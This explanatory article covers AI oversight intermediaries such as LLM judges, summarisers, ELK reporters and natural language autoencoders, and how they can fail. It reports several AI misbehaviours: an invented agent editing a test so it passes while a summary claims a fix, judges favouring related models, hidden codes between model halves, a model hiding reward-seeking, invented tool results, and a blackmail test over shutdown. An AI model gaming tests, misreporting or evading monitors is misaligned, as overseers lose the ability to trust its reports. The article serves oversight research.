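# Trusted intermediaries in AI oversight and their conflicts of interest

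## What is an intermediary in AI oversight, and what makes one conflicted?

An intermediary in AI oversight is a model or person that reports on an AI system's output or conduct to an overseer, who must decide whether it is acceptable. The overseer might be an engineer approving a change to a program, a safety team inside an AI company, or a government institute that tests new models. The AI being judged is the system under review. Overseers use intermediaries because they often cannot read the output, have no time to read it, or don't know enough to check it. The intermediary translates the output, shortens it or gives a verdict on it, and the overseer then relies largely on that report to decide.

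The intermediary is usually an AI model too, and it often has some tie to the system under review. One company may have built both, or both may have learned from much the same text. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it makes errors in the system's favour more likely. A model can be conflicted in this sense without having a motive, although the term tends to suggest one when applied to people and in the professional rules that bind interpreters and auditors. A model that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks will approve them without intending to.

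### Language models and their relatives

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to predict the next word in a sequence by training on a very large quantity of text, called its training data. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to change how the model turns an input into an output. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, divides training into three stages: pre-training on text mostly from the internet, fine-tuning on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and an alignment stage that adjusts the model towards human preferences and safety requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the product of pre-training a "base model". Many writers use "fine-tuning" for everything after pre-training.

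*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning updates the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a thin layer over a neutral core. This matters when an intermediary is itself a model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model to write code and another to grade code. The two copies behave differently, but they started from identical weights, and no one can inspect the grading skill separately from what both copies inherited. Evaluators would need to measure how much that inheritance still affects the grades.

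A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under a shared name, such as Qwen, Llama or Claude. Models in a family usually share much of their data and methods. Models from different families can also be related through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which can come from another company.

Many systems under review are agents. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task over many steps with little human involvement.

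### Why overseers need something in between

Sometimes an overseer cannot read the output in its original form. A reviewer who reads only English cannot read notes in Korean, and no one can directly read an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in its computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an overseer may see into four tiers, from closest to the computation to furthest from it: activations and other internals, the raw reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, a summarised or filtered version of that text, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or distort it. For example, a company that summarises raw reasoning may leave out the hedges and changes of course that would have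 shown a reader how unsure the model was.

A more ordinary obstacle is the length of the logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record generated by the use of an AI system, including the user's instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, its commands to tools, the tools' outputs, and details such as timestamps. The paper advises researchers to read some transcripts in full, but calls reading all of them impractical for large datasets. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single test of an agent on machine-learning research that generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Other agents started by the main agent produced 89% of them. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours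 to read the whole record.

Many short items can also overwhelm human reviewers. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to have to approve commands one at a time by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and the company suspects that many did so by reflex. Since August 2026, an AI classifier has reviewed commands by default in new sessions on several of the company's plans.

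Some claims take only a minute to read, but an overseer still can't check them. Li and colleagues give an example from software security, in which a model reported that a piece of code was open to a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The model said that text containing null characters would cause the code to measure the text's length incorrectly. The report is fluent and sounds expert, but to see that it is wrong, a reader has to know that the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

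In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Intermediaries also have a drawback. Pilditch and colleagues, who build tools for model-assisted log reading, worry about "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

### Translator, summariser, judge

An invented case illustrates the three roles. A company runs payment software from a Korean supplier and asks a coding agent to repair its failing tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works correctly. The agent works overnight and leaves a log of 4,000 entries. One test checks that the system never charges a customer twice. The agent cannot get the software to pass this test, so it changes the value the test expects to match the faulty result.

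A translator restates in the overseer's language something the overseer cannot read. In this case it is a model that puts the supplier's Korean comments into English. The comment beside the double-charge test states that the expected value is fixed, meaning that no one may change it, and the translator writes "duplicate charge value: fixed". As a translation this is defensible, but to someone skimming the log it looks like a finished repair. (Other translators turn activations into sentences, which is harder to check because there is no bilingual person to ask.)

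A summariser shortens a record that the overseer could read but has no time to. Engineers already use such summaries for incident reports and shift handovers, and *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, says their usefulness depends on staying faithful to concrete evidence. Here the summariser compresses 4,000 entries into a paragraph that ends by saying the agent fixed the duplicate-charge problem and all tests now pass. The tests do pass, but the agent did not fix the problem. The engineer could discover this by opening the log at the right entry, but the paragraph doesn't identify that entry.

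A judge gives a verdict or a score. Researchers call a language model that does this an LLM judge, "LLM-as-a-judge" or an autograder. In the example, a second model reads the log, with the translated comments, and gives the night's work 9 out of 10. The engineer sees the score and the paragraph and approves the change.

Because both models read the same ambiguous translation, she has less than two independent opinions, though she probably feels she has two. If the judge had read the summary instead of the log, its score would have added nothing on this point except a number. A bare score is also the hardest of the three reports to check, because it contains no statements to compare with the record. Some designs try to give the judge more to work with. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of the judge.

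The classifier in Claude Code is a working example of a judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which one Claude model judged a Claude agent's actions, so the judge and the system it reviewed belonged to the same model family. The engineers showed the judge the user's messages and the agent's commands but withheld the agent's own explanations, because they might have led the judge to a bad decision.

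### False passes and false alarms

An intermediary's report can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a report that all is well when it is not, like the 9 out of 10 above. A false alarm is a report of trouble where there is none, for example if the judge had flagged the agent for deleting its own temporary files. Anthropic measures both kinds of error in its classifier. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

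Keeping the two rates separate is important because overall accuracy can be high even when the false-negative rate, which matters more, is poor. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A judge approves 2 of the dangerous actions and blocks 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.8%, but its false-negative rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is about 5%. A judge that approved every action would be 99% accurate and would stop none of the dangerous ones.

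Someone usually investigates a false alarm and finds the mistake, but a false pass gives nobody a reason to look. An overseer who learns about errors only from complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms and may respond by making the judge more lenient.

A judge's false passes suggest a conflict of interest when it passes bad work from a system it is tied to more often than equally bad work from other systems. A single false pass does not prove a conflict. In the buffer-overflow case, Li and colleagues gave the faulty analysis and the reference answer to a jury of three OpenAI models, and all three accepted the analysis, even though OpenAI had not built the model under review. A high rate of false passes does not prove a conflict either, since the judge may be lenient towards everyone.

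### Three ways a tie can spoil a report

Such a difference can arise in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because the engineer sees the same 9 out of 10 in each.

The intermediary may miss the same kinds of errors that the system makes. If agent and judge both learned from public code in which programmers often edit tests that keep failing so that they pass, the judge may not flag such an edit. This isn't favouritism, since the judge would approve the same edit from any other system, but its misses coincide with this particular agent's errors. Say the agent gets one change in ten wrong, and the judge misses one error in ten when it reviews unrelated systems. If that miss rate held for this agent, one change in a hundred would be both wrong and approved. If the judge missed every error that the agent makes, the figure would be one in ten, and the judge would be useless as a check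 on the agent. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes the problem using principal-agent theory, the study of how people control those who act for them. A principal who cannot evaluate the work appoints a monitor, and then has to oversee the monitor as well. If all commercial models have similar training data, that monitor may miss exactly the failures that are most widespread.

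A judge can spot an error and still score the work higher because it resembles what the judge would have written. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call this "affinity bias", a term borrowed from research on human interviewers, who tend to prefer candidates like themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) defines a narrower version, "family-conditioned preference", as extra support for a candidate from the judge's own model family. It offers the plausible explanation that judges may favour text they find easy to predict, and text from the same family is easier for them to predict.

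The intermediary may instead act to protect the system. It detects the edited test but leaves the edit out of its report, because a bad report would lead the company to retrain or withdraw the agent, or would embarrass the firm that made both the agent and the intermediary. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of how models treat controversies about their makers, raises the possibility that judge models are partial to their own company. If the report changes with the consequences for the system while the evidence stays the same, the problem is worth taking seriously whether or not a model can want anything.

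That last point suggests testing for protection by keeping the log identical, varying what the intermediary learns about the stakes or about who made the agent, and seeing whether its report changes. A model that recognises the test may behave well while it lasts, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. A test for familiarity keeps the quality of the work fixed and varies how closely it resembles the judge's own, either by rewording the work or, as *Who Judges Matters* does, by giving the same candidate to judges from different model families. Neither test would expose a blind spot the judge shares with the system it judges. Finding one requires establishing the truth by other means, such as running the code or asking an expert, and then comparing the errors the judge misses on related and unrelated systems. More votes from other models are a poor substitute. *A Statistical Framework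 for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that models may agree because they each reasoned their way to the answer, saw the same test questions in training, or inherited the same decision-making habits, and that the agreement looks the same in every case.

A remedy for one of these problems also doesn't fix the others. Deleting the agent's name from the log might stop a judge from protecting the agent, but the familiar style would remain. Rewording the log might remove that style, but the judge would still treat editing a test as acceptable.

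### What "trusted" can mean

Developers and overseers often call an intermediary "trusted", but the word can mean different things. A company might call an AI judge trusted because it did well on a test of coding knowledge (a claim about competence), because no one has caught it misreporting (honesty), or because another firm built it (independence).

The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that judging trustworthiness means judging honesty, competence and reliability, according to the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from the United Kingdom's assessment of university research, gives a fuller statement of her view, adding that one judges these qualities "in the relevant matters". For example, a model that grades school essays well may be very bad at reviewing payment software. Independence, which is not on her list, is a different sort of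 property because it depends on the relationship between the judge and the party being judged. The same judge can be independent when it reviews one company's agent and conflicted when it reviews another's.

An intermediary can have any of the three without the others. The judge that gave 9 out of 10 may be skilled at evaluating code and report its findings accurately, but still share the agent's blind spot about edited tests. The engineer could replace it with a small model from an unrelated developer. That model would be independent, but it may well give the change a 9 too if it can't interpret the payment code.

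## Can a translator be checked by someone who cannot read the original?

The engineer with the ambiguous Korean comment could have asked a Korean speaker what it meant. In a thought experiment from AI safety, there is plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, but nobody speaks both languages and no text exists in both. A language model trained on all of this text becomes fluent in each language. It has probably learned enough to translate Klingon fairly well, but its developer still needs a way to reward it for translating correctly.

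Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers is better. That fails for translation when the person cannot read the original. Someone who knows no Klingon, for example, cannot tell whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". Having two models argue about the word wouldn't obviously help her, because the evidence would be many phrases that each slightly favour one meaning, and the meaning of each phrase would depend on other words that are just as uncertain.

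The developer could instead test whether a translation is useful by giving the person an English guide to Klingon and measuring how well she predicts the next word in new Klingon passages. A guide full of random meanings would probably fail, but a guide could pass without explaining the language, for example if it were a second copy of the model that made the predictions for her.

Activations pose the same problem in practice, since nobody can read them directly.

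### An honest reporter and a human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a version of this problem involving cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering, but a person watching the cameras would not know about it.

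A second model, the reporter, translates the first model's internal state into answers to people's questions. Suppose cameras monitor a diamond and the overseer asks whether it is still there. To train the reporter, people write questions and answers about simple situations where they can tell what happened.

The reporter could learn to answer these questions in two ways. An honest reporter puts what the model's internal state contains about the diamond into words, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls "direct translation" (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). A "human simulator" works out what the cameras show and gives the answer a person would infer from that. Both get every training question right, because people's inferences are correct in those situations. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers that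 the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

An overseer cannot tell which reporter she has by its fluency, since both write good English. Checking whether its answers are consistent doesn't help either. She might ask about the diamond in twenty different wordings, or ask whether anyone entered the room and whether the alarm is working. The human simulator's answers would fit together, because they all come from one coherent but mistaken account of what happened. They would also match what she sees on the screen, while the honest reporter's would not, so she might choose the wrong reporter if she picked the one that seemed more consistent with the evidence.

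ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a check that rewards reporters for giving more varied answers, or answers that change when the model's internal state changes. This might catch a reporter that always repeats what the camera footage shows. The document also gives a counterexample, in which the reporter treats the internal state as a random number and uses it to pick one of many stories that fit the footage. Its answers vary and depend on the internal state, but they don't reveal what the model knows.

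To distinguish the two reporters, a tester needs a case where a person with the same evidence would be wrong but the tester knows the truth from another source. Such cases are hard to find for activations, so researchers have looked for a test that requires no outside knowledge.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a translator they built at Anthropic for language model activations. The model under review, called the target model, processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an activation for every token. The translator, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns one token's activation at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the stack, into a few short passages of English.

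One half of the NLA, the verbaliser, is a copy of the target model that writes the English description. Words enter a language model as lists of numbers, so the researchers can insert an activation where one word of a fixed prompt would go. The rest of the prompt asks the copy to describe what the activation means. The other half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model that has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the original text or activation, and estimates the activation. Comparing this estimate with the original activation is a round-trip test, like translating an English version back into Korean and comparing the result with the source.

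The two halves learn together. Training adjusts the reconstructor so that its estimates come closer to the original activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A description scores higher if the reconstructor gets closer to the activation when it reads it. The researchers measure the error as the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, and report the overall result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

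$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

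This score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up. So they first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would have to be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start.

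The verbaliser therefore learns what an explanation looks like from a model that was given the text but not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Other ties could also become conflicts of interest. Both halves are copies of the system under review, which may help them interpret its activations, and they are trained on a score that depends only on how well they work together. When the target is a Claude model, the model that wrote the summaries is also a Claude model.

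### What the round trip can miss

A back-translation can match the original even when the translation misleads its reader. In the payment example, a second model might well translate "fixed" in "duplicate charge value: fixed" back into the Korean word for "not to be changed", which would match the original comment exactly. The engineer reading the English would still believe that someone had repaired the fault.

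Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that to rebuild an activation from its explanation, the reconstructor needs to know which activation it is, but not what the activation does. In their example, an explanation says that a state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to identify the activation, someone could delete the part about softening bad news without lowering the reconstruction score. Replacing that part with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. The score therefore barely tests the claim about what the model is doing, which is the part an overseer would care about most.

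An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows that an NLA can score well even when its explanations are mostly false. The experimenters trained one NLA normally and another on false statements written by Claude. They had asked Claude to identify the important features of each snippet and then write something related but false. After the warm start, the second NLA had an FVE of only 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal one. By the end of the main training, it had nearly caught up, at 0.68 against 0.70. But when Claude Opus 4.8 compared the second NLA's explanations with the source texts, it rated 99.3% of the claims implausible, meaning untrue of the text.

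The normal NLA also did badly. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training, even though its reconstructions improved. These results come from one small model and a small set of training documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named people and things, and 24% about details. The comparison is rough because the models and graders differ, but it gives no reason to think a higher FVE means more truthful explanations.

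False text can work so well for two likely reasons. First, Claude usually quoted the last words of the snippet correctly even when it was supposed to make everything up, and those words may carry most of the useful information. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may have varied with the text in a regular way the reconstructor could learn. Similarly, if a translator always writes "cat" for "dog", a back-translator who has learned this can restore the original perfectly, but other readers will be misled.

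The main training removes some kinds of bad text. When the experimenters had Claude end every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence and then dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. But the training doesn't push the verbaliser to drop a false statement that helps to identify the activation.

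Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the same weakness, which they call confabulation, in their own NLAs. When the text was about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. They found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that claims which recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average, but the results were too noisy to identify which claims in an explanation were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

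### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The study used a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and ordinary web text. The verbaliser wrote an explanation, which was scored from the reconstructor's output on a scale from 0 (no better than a mismatched activation) to 1 (perfect). A language model then picked out the specific claims in the explanation and changed them one at a time, leaving the rest alone. The reconstructor read each edited version, and Dingeto compared its score with the original's. If the score fell by more than a set threshold, the reconstruction depended on the changed claim, and Dingeto counted that claim as "grounded".

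The original explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims counted as grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). By this measure, a verbaliser could get most of the specific claims wrong and still score almost as well.

This works only if the edits are very precise. Dingeto tried two models as editors. One made a valid single-claim change only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote surrounding text, and these extra changes made claims appear grounded about seven times as often. The other, used for the main results, made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

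A claim can be true even if the reconstructor doesn't use it, so the 2% figure doesn't mean that the other 98% of claims were false. The figure is also a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In one control, the activation did contain the topic, but a related procedure recovered it only 28% of the time. Dingeto also looked for the missing details with probes, which are simple readouts trained to detect particular information in an activation. The probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. Many of the details were therefore probably never in the activation, and the verbaliser may have guessed them.

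*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft paper, reports a similar result. The study also used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with 40 conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several explanations into activations, and the study recorded which came closest to the real activation. The conversation's own explanation came closest in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but only 60.2% of the time against copies of itself with one claim changed. The 95% interval for that figure, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

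In one of these copies, "trademark" became "copyright" and everything else stayed the same. Changing a single claim like this increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, measured as the angle between two activations. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true explanation affected the reconstruction more than making one of its claims false.

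The 60.2% figure may understate how well the reconstructor can detect false claims. Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's original explanation is true, although other experiments found that many specific claims are not. If the original claim was already false, the test compared two false claims, and we would expect a result near 50%. The test also covered only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, and its single-claim comparison used one NLA and 35 conversations. False claims about what a model intends could be easier or harder to detect.

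### Codes that only two models share

A round trip, in which a reconstructor rebuilds the original from the translation, can fail as a check because the reconstruction depends too little on individual claims. It can also fail because the translator and reconstructor share a private code, where the reconstructor uses a false claim as a signal for something else. Detecting a private code requires knowing both whether the reconstructor uses a claim and whether the claim is true.

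Dingeto created a setting in which both could be measured. A tiny language model learned from 120,000 short stories that followed a template, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation could not contain the last two. Because the stories came from a template, no judge was needed to decide which claims were true.

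In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass. The verbaliser wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, and its explanation scored 0.94. Flipping "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and flipping "mirror" by 0.11, so the reconstructor was using both false words. Flipping "Mia", which was correct, lowered the score by only 0.01. Similar patterns appeared in all five normally trained pairs.

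To find out whether these were private codes, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's output, then used it to repeat the flips on the same explanations. With the original reconstructor, between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded positions were grounded, depending on the run. With the independent one, this fell to between 8% and 23%. The true claims that had been grounded remained so. A reconstructor that was simply worse would have lost those too, so the false words carried information only for the model that had learned alongside the verbaliser.

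An overseer of human translators could do something similar by sending the English version to a back-translator from another agency, who wouldn't know that the first two always write "market" for "forest". The back-translator's training must also be independent, because two agencies that learned from the same faulty dictionary could share the convention.

The NLAs that researchers have released or used on Claude show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. In Dingeto's test of the released Qwen NLA, explanations kept 89% of their score after paraphrasing but only 4% after the main content words were masked. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite the explanations and found that a rewrite typically lost 2.1% of the difference between one conversation's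 explanation and another's. About 5% of rewrites lost more than a quarter of that difference, and these could not be identified from their wording. The rewriting model was also a Qwen model, so it may have shared some conventions with the NLA.

These tests mainly rule out codes that depend on particular wording, and are weaker against codes in which the false statement itself carries the information. A careful paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still puts her at the market, and the original reconstructor might decode this as the forest. An independent reconstructor is a better test here, if someone also knows where Mia really was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that an NLA would eventually develop hidden codes with enough training, though they haven't seen this happen in their warm-started runs.

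### Changing the activation and watching the model

A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a translation is true. Claim flipping and an independent reconstructor are still worth using, but they only measure what a reconstructor relies on. The most reliable checks compare the translation with something outside the NLA, such as the target model's behaviour, its training data or a fact the tester already knows.

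One way to check a translator without reading the original is to intervene in the target model. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". When they suppressed the internal feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

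Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA for a similar test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They subtracted one result from the other, added the difference to the model's real activation and let the model continue. It switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some completions were odd.

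In another test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Altering the activation in a random direction had less effect. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

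Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments link the activation to the model's choice, but don't think the link establishes what the activation is. It might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. The test is better evidence that this state affects whether the model picks an even number than that the model believes even numbers earn a reward.

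Training records can provide more direct evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. They could read these examples themselves, so they no longer needed to trust the NLA.

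### When nobody knows the right answer

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better than usual. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test. According to the NLA, it was thinking that the scenario seemed "designed to manipulate me".

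No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's reports changed when they should. They compared test transcripts with ordinary use, altered the model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested, and rewrote test questions to look more realistic. For each transcript, they took explanations from 50 random points in the model's response and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model flagged any of them as showing awareness of being tested. The share of transcripts counted as aware generally rose and fell as the researchers predicted. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in 7 of those tests the model never mentioned being tested.

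A transcript is flagged if even one of its 50 explanations is flagged, so small grading errors could add up. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per explanation would flag about 5% of transcripts if the errors were independent. The results from ordinary use are more reassuring, since only 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests.

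The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Even explanations of words right next to such a statement often failed to mention it. The researchers advise using the results to compare tests with each other, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

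Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection. The three comparisons show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state might only represent that a prompt sounds artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Rewriting a question to sound more natural would change those features too. The objection is close to ARC's problem with the human simulator, because a verbaliser could produce much the same pattern by describing what a person would expect the model to think about an obvious test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is less likely for an NLA than for a model answering direct questions, because the verbaliser sees one activation and not the whole conversation. But one activation may contain enough information for the verbaliser to guess what a person would expect.

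### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a translator without reading the original by giving a model a secret themselves. For an audit test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The earlier researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, while hiding the reason.

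An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to investigate this model and explain its behaviour. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations linked this to known biases in reward models. A person reading the recipe would have had no reason to infer this connection, so the result is good evidence that an NLA can provide information beyond what the visible text suggests.

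An NLA helped the agents find the reason behind the odd behaviours, but not significantly more of the behaviours themselves. When the agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented study, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, as the output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

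Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. The researchers added a clause to an existing grading guide because they found that it undervalued evidence from inside the model. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the guide until the grader agreed with them, before using it on every run. The added clause seems reasonable, but it raises scores for the kind of evidence that NLAs provide. Agreement on the 22 reports is also weak evidence of accuracy on new ones, because the researchers had adjusted the guide to fit them. The target, the NLA, the investigator and the grader were all Claude models and could share biases, but the researchers limited this risk by using a case where they knew the correct answer from the start.

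Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed more tests of this kind for Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Mossing had also worked on the original NLAs. They collected blog posts by people of known age, extracts from books of known date, and English essays by people whose native languages were known. Across 32 ways of asking, Qwen usually identified these facts better from the NLA's explanations than from the texts. The explanations therefore contained information that the model had but did not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might have had less use for the NLA.

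Another test measured whether an NLA could reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it chose the marked answer, the researchers removed the mark and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer, it would have made the mistake anyway. A judge then read the NLA's explanation and tried to tell which case it was. In a third test, the researchers gave Qwen office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. The NLA's explanations of these cases sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of explanations of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm.

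Bazzani and Mossing also improved the NLA by letting it read several layers and earlier parts of the text. At the end of training, they added a short phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The improved NLA beat the original on most tests and made more accurate claims. Opus 4.8 also graded that accuracy, so part of the gain could come from the NLA learning what Opus 4.8 accepts. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, an explanation that had named a Korean language club at a particular university changed to mention an "academic event or presentation".

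The improvements did not help with the misleading marks. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions, and if so, no translator could report it. Performance got worse on some other tests during long training, including one on the methods the model used to solve maths problems, even as the reconstructions got better. Developers who used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training would have had a less useful translator.

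### Reading the activation a second way

Šekrst and Geld point out that outside checks are most available where overseers need them least. If researchers plant a secret in a test model, they can check an explanation against it, but they have no known answer to compare with when a model has a hidden goal of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating an NLA's explanation as a hypothesis to confirm by other methods, but there may be no other method that can confirm such a goal.

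Dingeto proposes preparing for this while the target model is in training. The method, RECAP, adds small readouts that have to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, such as which of 64 words appeared in the recent text. This pushes the model to store those facts in an easily readable form. Afterwards, an overseer can train a new probe on the activations and compare its output with the verbaliser's claims. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% in a model without this training.

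The probe also worked when the explanations were deliberately falsified. Dingeto replaced true words in the explanations with whichever false words lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would have caused. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, because it reads the activation, which editing the explanation cannot change. Without RECAP, the same kind of probe did no better than chance.

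The protection covers only the facts the developer chose. For other words, the probe was no better than in an ordinary model, so a developer would have to decide in advance what an overseer might need to check. Nobody at Anthropic had thought to check whether Opus 4.6 took its English-speaking users for Russians until the NLA's explanations suggested that it did. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra readouts.

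## How can a reader tell what a summary leaves out?

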